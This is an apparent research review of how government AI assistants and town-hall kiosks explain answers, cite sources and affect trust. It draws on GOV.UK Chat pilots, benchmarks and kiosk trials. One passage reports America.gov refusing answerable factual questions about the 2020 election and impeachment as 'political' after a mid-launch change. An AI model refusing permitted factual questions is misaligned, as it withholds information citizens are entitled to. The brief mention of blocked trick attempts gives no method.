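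According to the abstract, the steps nevertheless made people more effective at finding information. This claim rests on an indirect effect, in which the steps raised the rating of the information and people who gave higher ratings also solved more tasks (β = 0.207, p = .006). The estimated indirect effect is 0.204 × 0.207 = 0.042, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.104. Because the interval starts at zero, the evidence for this effect is borderline. The steps had no significant direct effect on the number of tasks solved (β = 0.037, p = .697).

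The second link in that calculation is also only a correlation. Who saw the steps was random, but who found the information clear was not. People rated the information after the tasks, so those who had found all three figures may have called it clear and complete partly because they had succeeded.

### From understanding to trust

Schelhorn and colleagues also examine trust in government. People who rated the information higher also thought the Texas government more transparent (β = 0.409), and those who thought it more transparent trusted government more (β = 0.699). The paper concludes that the design increases both perceived transparency and trust.

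Both links are correlations between answers that the same people gave in the same questionnaire. Ripamonti (2024), who reviewed 46 studies in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, describes how cheerful people may rate the government higher than gloomy people do on both openness and trustworthiness, even if neither opinion affects the other. Surveys often find that transparency and trust go together, but experiments, which largely avoid this problem, give more mixed results.

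The Texas trial was an experiment, so its four groups offer a more direct test. When the chat appeared beside the catalogue, average trust was slightly lower with steps than without them (3.57 against 3.68), but it was higher with steps when people used the chat alone (4.10 against 3.78). Chance could easily explain either difference. The paper's analysis of trust is based on people's ratings of the information and leaves out which version they used, so it doesn't make this comparison.

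Even if all three relationships were causal, the effect would be small. Multiplying the coefficients gives 0.204 × 0.409 × 0.699 = 0.058, which corresponds to about 0.2 points of trust on the seven-point scale for steps beside the catalogue. A trial would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The Texas data neither show nor rule out such an effect.

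Research on government transparency in general suggests expecting only modest gains in trust. The meta-analysis *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 436 results from 49 studies and found a positive average effect on trust of 0.13. The effect was weaker when people got the information through a computer, as they would at a kiosk. *Transparency and trust*, which reports three experiments on online disclosure by a government organisation, calls transparency a "hygiene factor" because it didn't raise trust, but people disappointed by how open the organisation was could end up trusting it less.

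Explanations may do more for trust in a particular service than for trust in the government behind it. *Improving the use of public e-services through explainability* (Fahr, Förster and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in Germany's official inflation calculator, which works out a personal inflation rate from what someone spends each month. The new version showed people, in plain words, which three kinds of spending contributed most to the gap between their rate and the official one, and let them change the amounts to see the effect. In a randomised trial with 204 people, average trust was 3.52 out of 5 with the explanations and 3.33 without, and perceived usefulness was 3.68 with them and 3.38 without.

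Both differences were statistically significant, though they too come from ratings. The calculator also applies a fixed formula rather than using a language model, so its explanations are much less likely to support a wrong result. The extra trust is less justified for an assistant that answers one question in five incorrectly.

More trust in government is also a doubtful goal for a tool that helps citizens examine public spending. Suppose a resident learns from the kiosk that the council spent the parking income on a new car for the mayor. If this is true, the assistant has served her well, but she will probably trust the council less. A council that judged the assistant by trust scores would count this as a failure.

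### Hiding the tables

People who used chat alone rated the information much higher than people who also had the catalogue (5.39 against 4.46 when neither group saw the steps), although Schelhorn and colleagues had expected the catalogue to help people understand the data. Those using chat alone also solved more tasks, 62% against about 52% when averaged over the versions with and without steps, and chance is unlikely to explain this difference. Removing the catalogue improved people's results more than adding the steps did.

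The authors call this a "transparency paradox" and attribute it to information overload. Among the 58 people who had both the catalogue and the steps, more clicks on the tables were associated with lower ratings of the information (p = .049). This is consistent with overload, but people may also have turned to the tables because the assistant's answer had already confused them.

Based on this evidence, they recommend that portals open with the chat and hide the raw tables by default. They argue that publishing data doesn't make a government transparent to people who can't interpret it. A citizen who wants one figure gains little from 1,000 rows, and the assistant can give it to her without that complexity. Experts may still need the tables for checking, which is a reason to keep them available. However, the trial didn't test this exact arrangement. Its chat-only groups had no catalogue to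 open, so the results don't show how many people would look for a hidden one or whether it would help them.

Some would have had reason to look. Before the trial, the researchers had another model write 15 questions based on the three tasks, then put each one to the assistant ten times. It answered correctly in 80% of the 150 runs. Most of its errors came from failing to find the right table or column, leaving out a filter, confusing millions with billions, or reporting the largest value instead of the total.

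The plain-language steps could expose some of these errors. Suppose a resident asks how much the town spent on road repairs last year, and the assistant returns the largest single payment. If she reads attentively, she can spot the mistake when the description of the query says "I looked for the highest payment for road repairs", but not when it says "I worked out spending on road repairs". A mix-up between thousands and millions probably wouldn't appear in the description, but she might catch it if she saw the table's heading, which often gives the units.

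So keeping answers simple does conflict, to some extent, with letting people check them. Schelhorn and colleagues write that hiding the catalogue may make answers harder to verify and that their design doesn't resolve this conflict. A kiosk could reduce it by showing only the few rows behind the answer, with their headings and units, and a button for the whole table. A resident could check a sum of four payments herself, but not a sum of 4,000, for which the council's published total would be more useful to her than the rows.

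The 80% figure also affects how to read the ratings. The authors concede that, because the assistant was usually right, the steps may have reassured people, who then accepted the answers without much thought. They propose a further study of what people do when the assistant is wrong. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, so it is a serious possibility that people accepted the assistant's answers too readily.

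Reassurance can't fully explain the task results, however. Participants solved only 57% of the tasks overall, although the assistant had answered 80% of the test questions correctly. Schelhorn and colleagues suggest that many people couldn't word their requests precisely enough. If so, a kiosk might help them more by asking a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean the calendar year or the budget year?", than by describing its steps. Kiosk visitors would presumably need this help at least as much, since participants were paid and spent 21 minutes on three questions, and few visitors will spend that long.

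### What citizens say they want

What people say they want doesn't match either a full catalogue or a bare chat. In *Designing for AI Transparency in Public Services*, Schmager, Gupta and colleagues watched 28 people in Norway use a mock-up of a welfare service. It asked for their consent to let AI predict how long their sick leave would last, so that a case handler could decide whether they needed a meeting about extra support. Participants could read about the law, the data and the case handler's role, and open a chart of Shapley values showing which factors mattered most in the predictions.

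Several participants found the language too technical, and the chart was poorly received. One person called it "too academic", and another understood what it showed but not why it was there. People who knew process diagrams from work liked the diagram of the whole process, but it confused some of the others. Several participants found a table listing each kind of data and the reason for using it far too long, but many were glad to have it, including some who hadn't read it properly.

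After using the mock-up, 65% felt comfortable with AI in public services, up from 53%. In a group of 28, that is a difference of about three people, and no comparison group used a version without the explanations. Norwegians may also be unusually easy to reassure. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* (Schmager, Grøder and colleagues, 2024), a related interview study, attributes its interviewees' positive attitudes partly to high trust in government. If so, trust in government makes people more willing to accept the AI, which reverses the order of the chain in the Texas study.

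*Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) reports a larger test of the idea that people like information to be available even if they never read it. In two US survey experiments, the researchers told some participants about the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to government records, or about open government data. They expected this to raise trust in government agencies, but knowing about the Act made no difference or lowered trust slightly. People can evidently value access to information without thinking better of the agency that provides it.

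An explanation also does not necessarily make people more willing to use a government chatbot. Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, had 1,058 people in Estonia read two short stories, one about asking a chatbot how to renew a passport and the other about using one to get medical help and book an appointment. The chatbot explained its outcome in plain language in some versions and gave no explanation in others. On a seven-point scale, the explanation changed people's willingness to use the chatbot by 0.04 points in the passport story and 0.07 in the medical one, and neither change was significant.

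Willingness was linked to how useful people thought the chatbot was and how much they trusted the technology. It had no significant link to trust in government in either story. The analysis may understate the effect of explanations because it compared people who gave the same ratings for usefulness and for trust in the technology, and they seem to have given those ratings after reading the stories. If an explanation increased willingness by making the chatbot seem more useful, this method would have hidden that part of its effect.

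The Estonian participants also had no personal stake in the answers, and demand for explanations seems to depend on what is at stake. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey of people who use language models, 67.9% definitely wanted some transparency about system instructions, and 11% wanted none. The remaining 21.1% said it depended on the situation, mentioning legal, medical and financial advice, and cases where the assistant refuses a request or something goes wrong. Presumably few of them would ask to see a kiosk's instructions after a question about opening hours, but someone who later learned that the kiosk had withheld information about the hardship fund might well want to.

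*Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* draws on 16 interviews and 144 survey comments about Atlanta's chatbot for reporting problems such as potholes. The chatbot matched keywords and didn't use a language model. When residents complained about a lack of transparency, they meant the city's handling of their reports, which one resident compared to a "black hole". The chatbot told them only whether a case was open or closed, and the system automatically closed some cases at a deadline even though nobody had fixed the problem.

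The interviewees wanted to know which department had the case, what stage the work had reached and when it would be finished. Most of them took an active interest in local affairs, so they may care more about procedure than the average visitor to a town hall. But someone applying for a parking permit would probably want much the same information. The kiosk would need access to the parking office's records, and the office would have to keep them up to date, because an explanation of the model's reasoning could not show where an application is.

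## What have governments found when the public uses these assistants?

In the 18 months to March 2026, more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat over 26,000 questions in two public pilots. Pilot users could ask a working service about their own tax, benefits or visas, whereas most participants in the experiments described so far judged prepared answers to questions someone else had chosen. The pilots produced good evidence on how often the assistant answers well, but much less on whether its links and warnings protect people when it answers badly.

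### How GOV.UK Chat keeps to official guidance

GOV.UK Chat gives its model only guidance from GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service filters the pages by their metadata (facts about a page, such as its type and date) to favour authoritative and current ones. The software splits each page along its headings and sends those headings to the model with the passage, so a line such as "you must apply within three months" arrives with the name of the benefit it belongs to.

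A search by meaning can still pick the wrong page, because an old news release about a benefit may resemble a question more closely than the current guidance does. Staff therefore reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each type a weight, which the software uses to re-rank the search results. For example, the software could multiply each page's similarity score by its weight. A news release with a similarity of 0.84 and a weight of 0.5 would score 0.42 and rank below guidance with a similarity of 0.75 and a weight of 1.

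The model then chooses from a fixed set of ways to respond. This set grew after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because GOV.UK Chat couldn't answer their questions with confidence as worded. It can now ask users what they mean. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant page.

One automatic check blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers, and another examines the draft answer. During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and the checks stopped all of them. This is little evidence of how well the checks catch ordinary mistakes. A polite, well-written answer that gives the wrong tax rule looks much like a correct one and would be harder for any check to catch.

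A new user of the app sees three opening messages, which describe what the assistant is for, encourage people to double-check its answers, and explain how the service uses their conversations. The app also shows a warning that the assistant can make mistakes, and a link for checking each answer against GOV.UK. The assistant therefore explains its answers mainly by linking to the source. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links alone made people accept fewer wrong answers, but links combined with a paragraph of explanation made little difference. Answers from GOV.UK Chat often include steps and details, so their links may also make little difference.

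### What the pilots measured

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools, including another language model, rated an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for content published on GOV.UK. Many answers failed because they addressed only part of the question.

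This standard is strict, so not all of the remaining 10% are false. But an incomplete answer can mislead someone as badly as a false one. The Government Digital Service's own criteria treat accuracy and completeness separately, and publishing a figure for each would be more useful than publishing one for both. Figures by topic would also be more useful, because the 90% is an average across all topics, while demand after the app release was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

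The assistant also answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers only to the questions it answered, out of 100 people with a question that GOV.UK covers, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get one that isn't accurate and 12 get none.

In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These figures appear to come from only 45 of the 641 people in the app pilot. The Government Digital Service lists 45 survey responses for the pilot, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. If that was the sample, the true share who found the assistant useful could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. People who liked the assistant may also have been more willing to reply.

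Users' ratings of usefulness are a poor guide to accuracy. In 2023, nearly 70% of users found the prototype useful, although the same early testing showed that it needed to become more accurate. This figure and the later one come from different groups, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that users' opinions rose as the answers improved.

Several other parts of the research were small too. In the web pilot, 99 people each did five timed tasks and 15 kept a diary for a week. In the app pilot, researchers watched 12 people use the service. Researchers can use these methods to learn why people misread an answer or ignore a link, but 12 people are too few to estimate how often they do.

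Users said they valued the direct links and being able to double-check, but neither the report on the pilots nor the launch announcement, the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), gives the share of users who opened a source or noticed an error. Users' comments don't show that they did either, and in the experiments by Ding and by Kim, most people didn't open the sources they were given.

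The Government Digital Service may already have some of the missing data. It analysed 4,764 journeys through the web version, and staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. If its logs record clicks, it could test the links as a safeguard by counting how many users opened them beneath answers that staff rated inaccurate. It could then run a short survey to find out what those users believed afterwards.

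Checking also takes time. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, which users found acceptable, though satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster replies in a test with 144 people. Showing the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest could make the wait feel shorter, but the current checks don't allow this, and the team expects that redesigning them would take substantial work. An operator that shows text before checking the whole answer may also have to withdraw a sentence that someone has already read.

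The accuracy figure probably applies to a kiosk better than the findings about users do. The same documents and model would produce similar answers to similar questions, although a council's pages may be less tidy than GOV.UK. But people joined the app pilot through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unreleased apps, so they had an iPhone and were willing to install test software, which may not be true of people using a kiosk.

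### Three answers about tax

After GOV.UK Chat officially launched in the app in May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tried it on common tax questions. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

One question was whether someone who had received £5,000 of bank interest needed to complete a tax return. The assistant correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, added that other circumstances might still require a return, and explained how the tax authority could collect the tax in other ways. The group considered this comprehensive and useful. Because the answer mentioned other conditions, a reader who opened the linked guidance would know what to look for, although this reader needs the link least.

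The group also asked whether someone who gave a house to a sister would owe capital gains tax. The assistant said they would not, but the tax rules generally treat a gift of property as a sale at market value. If a woman paid £150,000 for a flat to rent out and gave it to her sister when it was worth £250,000, she might owe tax on the £100,000 gain, even though she received no money.

A link under this answer would protect her only if she had a reason to open it, and she has none, because "no tax arises" appears to settle the matter and leaves her with nothing to fill in. If a kiosk's answer wrongly leads people to think they qualify for a parking permit, they still have to apply, and the parking office may notice the mistake. People who believe they owe no tax may not contact the tax authority at all. Even if she opened the guidance, she would have to recognise that "disposal" includes giving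 something away.

The third question was whether a person with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay the winter fuel payment, a government contribution to heating costs. The assistant first said no. This may be right for someone with no other income, but the rule depends on total taxable income, so a pensioner who also receives rent might have to repay. The assistant referred to the relevant guidance later in its answer.

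The source here was relevant, and a reader who followed it could have found the condition. The problem was the order, because someone who wants a yes or no may stop after the misleading opening sentence. The assistant could have put the condition first by saying, "It depends on your total taxable income, including any rent or savings interest." The reader then wouldn't need to open a page to learn about it.

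The winter fuel answer also shows why incomplete answers deserve as much attention as false ones. It would presumably count as inaccurate under the Government Digital Service's standard because it covered only part of the question. The missing part determined whether the answer was true for the person asking.

The group's tests are useful as examples but cannot provide an error rate. Tax Adviser calls them "more limited" than the government's testing and doesn't say how many questions the group asked. It reports that the assistant was less reliable on tax than the government's overall figure of about 90% would suggest. Both findings can be true, because a 90% average can include much weaker results on a hard subject. Even at 90%, about 100 of every 1,000 answers would fall short, and specialists who know where tax rules have exceptions would find some of them quickly.

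### What models do without the official pages

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* tested 11 models on questions about UK government services without giving them any documents to work from, so it gives an idea of what people get from a general chatbot that doesn't search official guidance. The Open Data Institute, a British organisation that works on access to data, led the project with researchers in the United States.

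The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write nine questions with answers for each page, for invented people of different ages, incomes, regions and levels of education. They based the style of the questions on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, to make them sound natural. After cleaning, they had 22,066 pairs. Three people reviewed the same 100 pairs twice, a small sample of the set, but the scoring treats every reference answer as correct.

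To score a model, the software breaks its answer into separate claims and compares them with the facts in the reference answer. It calculates two numbers:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the reference answer has four facts, and a model makes six claims, of which the reference supports three. Precision is 3/6 = 0.50, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and the score is 0.60. A model can therefore lose points by adding claims that the reference doesn't support or by leaving out facts.

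The researchers tested each model with a basic instruction, and then again after showing it three sample questions with answers. The results for six of the models were:

| | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Mean score after examples | Change in claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 0.86 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 0.80 | −3.4 |
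| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 0.80 | −0.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 0.82 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 0.80 | +1.9 |

Every model's median score is higher than its mean, because most answers scored well and a minority scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than Claude 4.5 Haiku but a lower mean, so its typical answer was better but its bad answers pulled the average down further. Bad answers matter more to a citizen with one question than they do in an average, because she can't tell from the score whether hers is one of them.

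The Open Data Institute gives examples of incorrect answers. One, from Llama 3.1 8B, was that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could have led someone to spend money needlessly. Another, from Qwen3-32B to a pregnant woman, was that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't.

The scores may be too high or too low. On average, Claude's answers contained about 17 more claims than the reference answers had facts, yet a median score of 0.92 means the judge must have accepted at least 86% of the claims in a typical answer. The reference answers averaged about 500 characters, so they can hardly have contained that many separate facts. The judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, probably accepted some claims that the reference didn't state, or counted one fact several times. A true claim can also lose points if it appears on GOV.UK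 but not in the reference answer.

The models almost never declined to answer. With the basic instruction, they did so for between 0% and 1.4% of the questions. The software that counted these cases wrongly flags about 0.7% of ordinary answers, and only Kimi K2's rate was clearly higher than that. GOV.UK contained the answers to all the questions, so declining was never the ideal response. The problem is that models usually answered even when they lacked the right information.

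GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered, many times more than any of these models. This makes it less convenient but may help it avoid answers it can't support. The Government Digital Service reports that its assistant scores higher on government questions than popular consumer assistants, but doesn't give the consumer assistants' scores.

Shorter answers also tended to score worse. After seeing the examples, six models made fewer claims per answer, and the mean score fell for five of them. Four others made more claims and scored higher. The Open Data Institute describes this as "forcing models to be more concise" and suggests that they then fail to prioritise GOV.UK. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the researchers showed the models sample answers without setting a length, and for three of the five models the score fell by only about 0.01. A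 score can also fall because a shorter answer leaves out a fact, even if everything in it is true.

The practical risk remains because a screen or spoken reply leaves little room for a long answer. If an operator tells its assistant to answer in two sentences, the assistant may leave out the exception, as the opening of the winter fuel answer did. An accuracy figure for long answers doesn't cover short ones, so the operator would need to test those separately.

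### How other governments show sources and limits

New Zealand's government website, Govt.nz, piloted an assistant that, like GOV.UK Chat, answered only from selected government sites. Govt.nz reports that 85% of participants found it more efficient than their previous ways of getting government information, but doesn't give the number of participants. The assistant sometimes drew on outdated pages when better ones were available, because it had no clear rules about which sources to prefer. GOV.UK Chat addresses this problem by giving different weights to different types of document. The New Zealand assistant also gave some wrong answers with too much certainty and made up some links.

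Govt.nz presents it as a success that showing sources, flagging uncertainty and being honest about limits increased people's trust, "even when answers were not perfect". That is a success if people relied less on answers flagged as uncertain and more on the others. But if they trusted every answer more, the sources and warnings made the assistant's mistakes easier to believe. The published account doesn't show which happened.

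Singapore began public testing of a government chatbot in August 2026. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the chatbot does not replace helplines or public-facing officers. People can learn from that statement what else they can use, which they couldn't from a warning about mistakes alone.

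A month earlier, Singapore had published voluntary guidelines for all providers of AI chatbots. Their central recommendation is a plain-language "info card", which a minister compared to a medicine label. According to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), the card should cover what the chatbot can and can't do, how the provider keeps it safe, how it uses data and where to report a concern. Some public agencies, including the National Library Board, plan to refer to the guidelines for their own chatbots. A visitor could learn from such a card that the assistant covers only national rules, but a general notice can't include warnings about particular answers.

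People can use Kazakhstan's eGov GPT to obtain services as well as to ask about them. Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT*, reports that by August 2026 it offered 50 services and had handled more than 20,000 requests, and that the ministry planned to add at least 150 services by the end of the year. The ministry's figures do not cover errors, and the report mentions neither sources nor warnings. When an assistant submits a request for someone, that person needs not only a link to the rules but also a chance to see what it is about to send, so that they can correct a wrong address or choice of benefit.

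Malaysia's MyGOV assistant can retrieve a person's government records, but SoyaCincau's *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026) found in August that it still answered some basic questions incorrectly. An assistant can use someone's records to personalise an answer and still get the general rule wrong.

The United States launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the site promises to base every answer on official government websites and link to the source pages. The site is more like a kiosk than GOV.UK Chat is, because it accepts spoken questions and requires no account, while the British app requires users to sign in. For now, it provides only information. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027,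 and *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that an executive order requires agencies to connect many of their services to the site.

America.gov's assistant states some of its limits in its answers. Scribner reports that when Axios chose one of the site's suggested questions, "How can I invest in my child's future?", the assistant replied that it couldn't give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed methods families typically use. A reader could easily take that list as advice, especially since the site suggested the question. The disclaimer clarifies the legal position but doesn't help the reader decide whether any of the methods would suit her.

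Links to sources can't explain why the site refused to answer some political questions. At launch, it answered questions about the 2020 presidential election from official sources, and the answers contradicted President Trump's claims. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that while he was still speaking at the launch event, the site began to reply that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when journalists asked whether Congress had impeached him. The answer is in official records, so a lack of sources can't be the reason for the refusal.

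The day after the change, some users still got answers while others got refusals, according to Lotz (2026) in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports speculation that the administration had interfered, but also notes that the site continued to contradict some of the president's other claims. A new instruction or a new filter on questions could produce this pattern. A government may have good reasons to keep a public assistant out of party politics, and according to its pages, the site doesn't offer "campaign or party information". But a user who first asked about the election on the afternoon of the change would have seen only the refusal, with nothing to show that the site had answered the same question earlier that day.

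## What changes when the assistant is a shared machine in a public building?

A kiosk may use the same model and documents as an app like GOV.UK Chat, but the visitor has less time and privacy, and fewer ways to check the answer. Unlike an app user, she also has a clerk a few metres away.

No one appears to have published a controlled trial of explanations at a physical kiosk. The evidence comes from pilots, surveys about ordinary kiosks and research on voice assistants in the home, so nobody can yet quantify how much a queue or a spoken reply weakens an explanation.

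### Machines already in use

Toshima, a ward of Tokyo, put an AI avatar at the ground-floor information desk of its main office on 15 June 2026. According to the ward's newsletter, *広報としま* (2026), the avatar answers visitors' questions, and a human operator at another site takes over when it can't. The city of Shizuoka is comparing a fixed terminal with a mobile robot at its Shimizu office until February 2027. Its announcement, *８月１０日 清水庁舎総合案内で AIアバターとロボットを活用した実証事業の開始* (2026), lists spoken and written guidance and the use of several languages as things to assess, but not explanations or sources.

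VietNamNet reports that a robot with a 21.5-inch screen in Hanoi's Cua Nam ward office takes requests by touch or speech, prints queue tickets and shows QR codes for online services. It also directs people to the right counter and connects them with officials for complex questions. Asia Business Daily's *Yongin City Introduces AI Civil Service Guidance System* describes a guidance device in the South Korean city that answers blind visitors in speech and deaf visitors in sign-language video.

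Sirma has voice kiosks in Bulgaria, and Perso Interactive AI has an AI guide at Nonsan City Hall in South Korea. Both companies describe these machines on sales pages, which are good evidence only that the machines exist. In El Paso County, Texas, residents use kiosks to file court forms, make payments and get legal guidance. Route Fifty's *3 ways AI kiosks are rewriting the civic engagement playbook*, the main account of these kiosks, reports that Spanish makes up 20% of use, but it calls for the same caution because a robot company's technologist wrote it.

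### The cost of 48 seconds

At 150 spoken words a minute, a 60-word answer takes 24 seconds. Adding a 120-word account of the steps behind it triples the listening time to 72 seconds. The visitor also has to wait for the answer to begin. PrimAssist, which answers from municipal documents in the Romanian town of Măgurele, takes 11 to 14 seconds on average, according to Interreg Danube's *Can Municipal AI Be Trusted?*. With a similar delay, one question at a kiosk would take about 37 seconds without the steps and about 85 seconds with them.

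The spoken steps add 48 seconds to each question, so a person waiting behind five others who each ask one question waits four minutes longer. Over a whole day, though, the added time is small. In late 2025 the company avatarin placed robots in Tokyo ward offices, with human operators speaking through them remotely. avatarin's *Demonstration of "Remote Resident Services at Multiple Locations from a Single Hub"* (2026) counts 1,470 cases in 42 days, or 35 a day, usually across two offices. An extra 48 seconds per case would have added 28 minutes a day in total.

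Visitors could find it hard to take extra time at a shared kiosk while others wait. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Most disabled users still find self-service kiosks difficult to use, says survey* (2025) reports a government survey of 540 disabled people in South Korea. Of the 277 who had used a kiosk, 58.1% had found it difficult. Their most common reason was pressure from people waiting in line, at 54%, compared with 26.1% for trouble finding buttons or menus and 5% for small text.

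Restaurant ordering machines caused most of the difficulty, and far fewer people named certificate dispensers, which are closer to what a town hall has. Still, someone who feels rushed while choosing from a menu is unlikely to ask the assistant to explain its steps. Even in Kim and colleagues' online experiment, where nobody was waiting, most participants never opened a source. Seoul's "It's Okay to Go Slow" campaign aims to let people use kiosks without prying eyes, according to the Seoul Metropolitan Government's *Business Introduction*. Placing the machine where the queue can't see it would probably help more than the campaign.

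One compromise is a short answer with a button for details. Since few people will press the button, the short answer has to include anything that could change the result. For the parking permit, the kiosk could say, "You pay half price if you get housing allowance and your car's papers show your address. If they show another address, please ask at desk 3." That is 26 words and takes about ten seconds. It leaves out the source, the hardship fund and any account of how the assistant reached its answer. The missing account matters least to the applicant, because it may not be faithful anyway. The hardship fund could save her money, so it would be worth adding "There may be other help with the cost," which takes another three seconds.

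### Hearing an explanation instead of reading it

A listener who misses a condition has to ask for it again, while a reader can look back. A spoken answer can't include a link she can follow, and hearing "source two" doesn't tell her what the source is. The assistant could instead say, "This comes from the council's parking page, updated in March." In four seconds, she would learn who is responsible for the rule and when the page was updated, but she still couldn't compare the answer with the page's wording. The screen can show that wording to people who can see and read it. For a blind visitor, the kiosk would have to read the sentence from the page aloud on request.

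Speech also introduces transcription errors. If the recognition software drops the word "don't" from "I don't get housing allowance", the assistant will answer the wrong question. A reply that begins "Because you receive housing allowance" gives her a chance to notice the mistake. So even a reason that reveals nothing about the model can help her check the transcription. Showing her question as text before answering would be a more direct check, though again only for someone who can read it.

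How the assistant speaks also matters. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), 140 older adults judged explanations from a voice assistant designed to help them live at home. The researchers varied the source of information behind the explanation and the assistant's personality, including how agreeable it was. Both affected people's perceptions, and the effect of each depended on the other. So if a council gave its kiosk a warmer voice, visitors might receive the same source differently. The study gives little idea of whether kiosk visitors would catch a mistake, because it measured what people thought of the explanations and concerned an assistant for the home, where users don't have a queue behind them.

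### Saying her circumstances out loud

A useful explanation includes the fact that decided the answer, which is often something the visitor would rather keep private. A woman applying for a parking permit can type "I receive housing allowance" without anyone noticing. If the machine then says aloud "You qualify because you receive housing allowance", people in the queue learn something about her income. The risk is greater for a woman asking about emergency housing, who may have to mention a violent partner. A machine that repeated this in a busy hall could put her in danger.

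Visitors in avatarin's trial also told the company they were worried about being overheard in an open space. The company doesn't say how many, but it had little reason to invent a drawback of its own product.

The kiosk can reveal less about the visitor by stating the general rule, as the 26-word answer does with "if you get housing allowance", and leaving her to apply it to herself. People nearby may still guess why she asked. The general wording also makes it harder for her to catch a transcription error, because the reply no longer repeats what the software transcribed. A private handset would let her hear the personal version, but she would still have to type her question to keep it private. Screen text large enough for someone with poor sight is also large enough for the next person in the queue to read. A blind visitor who can't type on a touchscreen has the fewest ways to keep her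 circumstances private.

Most kiosk visitors won't log in, so the assistant starts with no information about them. This protects them if the machine is badly secured, but they have to state their circumstances again on every visit. Not logging in also means the screen must clear itself when someone walks away. If it clears after 20 seconds, the next visitor is less likely to see the last one's answer, but a slow reader may lose the explanation halfway through. A "Do you need more time?" message would help with both problems, provided the kiosk also reads it aloud and hides the answer while it waits.

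### Slips and QR codes

Kiosk operators often restrict the browser to their own pages so that visitors can't leave other sites on the screen. A link to an ombudsman or to national guidance may therefore not open. A QR code lets visitors open the page on their own phones and read it in private, at their own pace, but some people use the kiosk because they have no smartphone or no mobile data.

A printed slip works for people without a phone. It can carry the answer, the relevant sentence from the council's page, the date and a desk number. It leaves out the rest of the page, including any exceptions further down, and it goes out of date when the rule changes. A QR code links to the whole current page, but it doesn't preserve the assistant's answer, and if the council edits the page, the user can't see what it said when they asked. Printing the code on the slip would give people with a phone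 both a record of the answer and access to the full current page. The Hanoi robot already prints tickets and displays codes, so the hardware isn't an obstacle.

Anyone who finds a printed slip in the kiosk's tray can read personal details on it, such as "receives housing allowance, aged 71". But without those details, neither the user nor a clerk can tell which facts the answer relied on. The kiosk could ask the user's permission before printing them. The slip may also be the user's only evidence of the answer if the operator, like PrimAssist's, stores no conversations.

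### The people who come to the counter

The closest thing to a test with kiosk visitors took place in a Japanese municipal office, where researchers built a prototype chatbot to answer questions about daycare applications. They asked 25 visitors to try it, and separately tested it on questions and answers collected from staff. Only a quarter of the visitors already knew about AI chatbots. Some struggled with the interface, especially with wording open questions to get the answers they needed. More than half found the chatbot useful, but its accuracy on the staff's questions was limited, mainly because the city's public documents didn't contain enough information.

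"More than half" of 25 people could be as few as 13. The difficulty people had wording a question is the more useful finding, because an explanation can't help someone who couldn't ask what she wanted to know. For this group, a few sample questions on the opening screen might help more than a list of sources under the answer.

Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, look back on their research with older users of voice assistants before and after language models arrived. They could not find a single quantitative measure that accurately captured success. A council that judges its kiosk by the number of completed conversations is likely to have the same problem, because a visitor who gives up and one who leaves satisfied may both walk away after one answer.

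Language can also make answers hard to check. Toshima's avatar works in Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean, according to the news aggregator Washinmura (2026). Of the ward's 297,511 residents, 38,902 (13%) are foreign nationals, and some of them will speak none of the four. Others may get an answer in Korean but be unable to read its Japanese source. The assistant can translate the source, but the translation is also generated and may repeat the answer's mistake. A slip with both versions side by side would at least let a Japanese-speaking clerk compare them.

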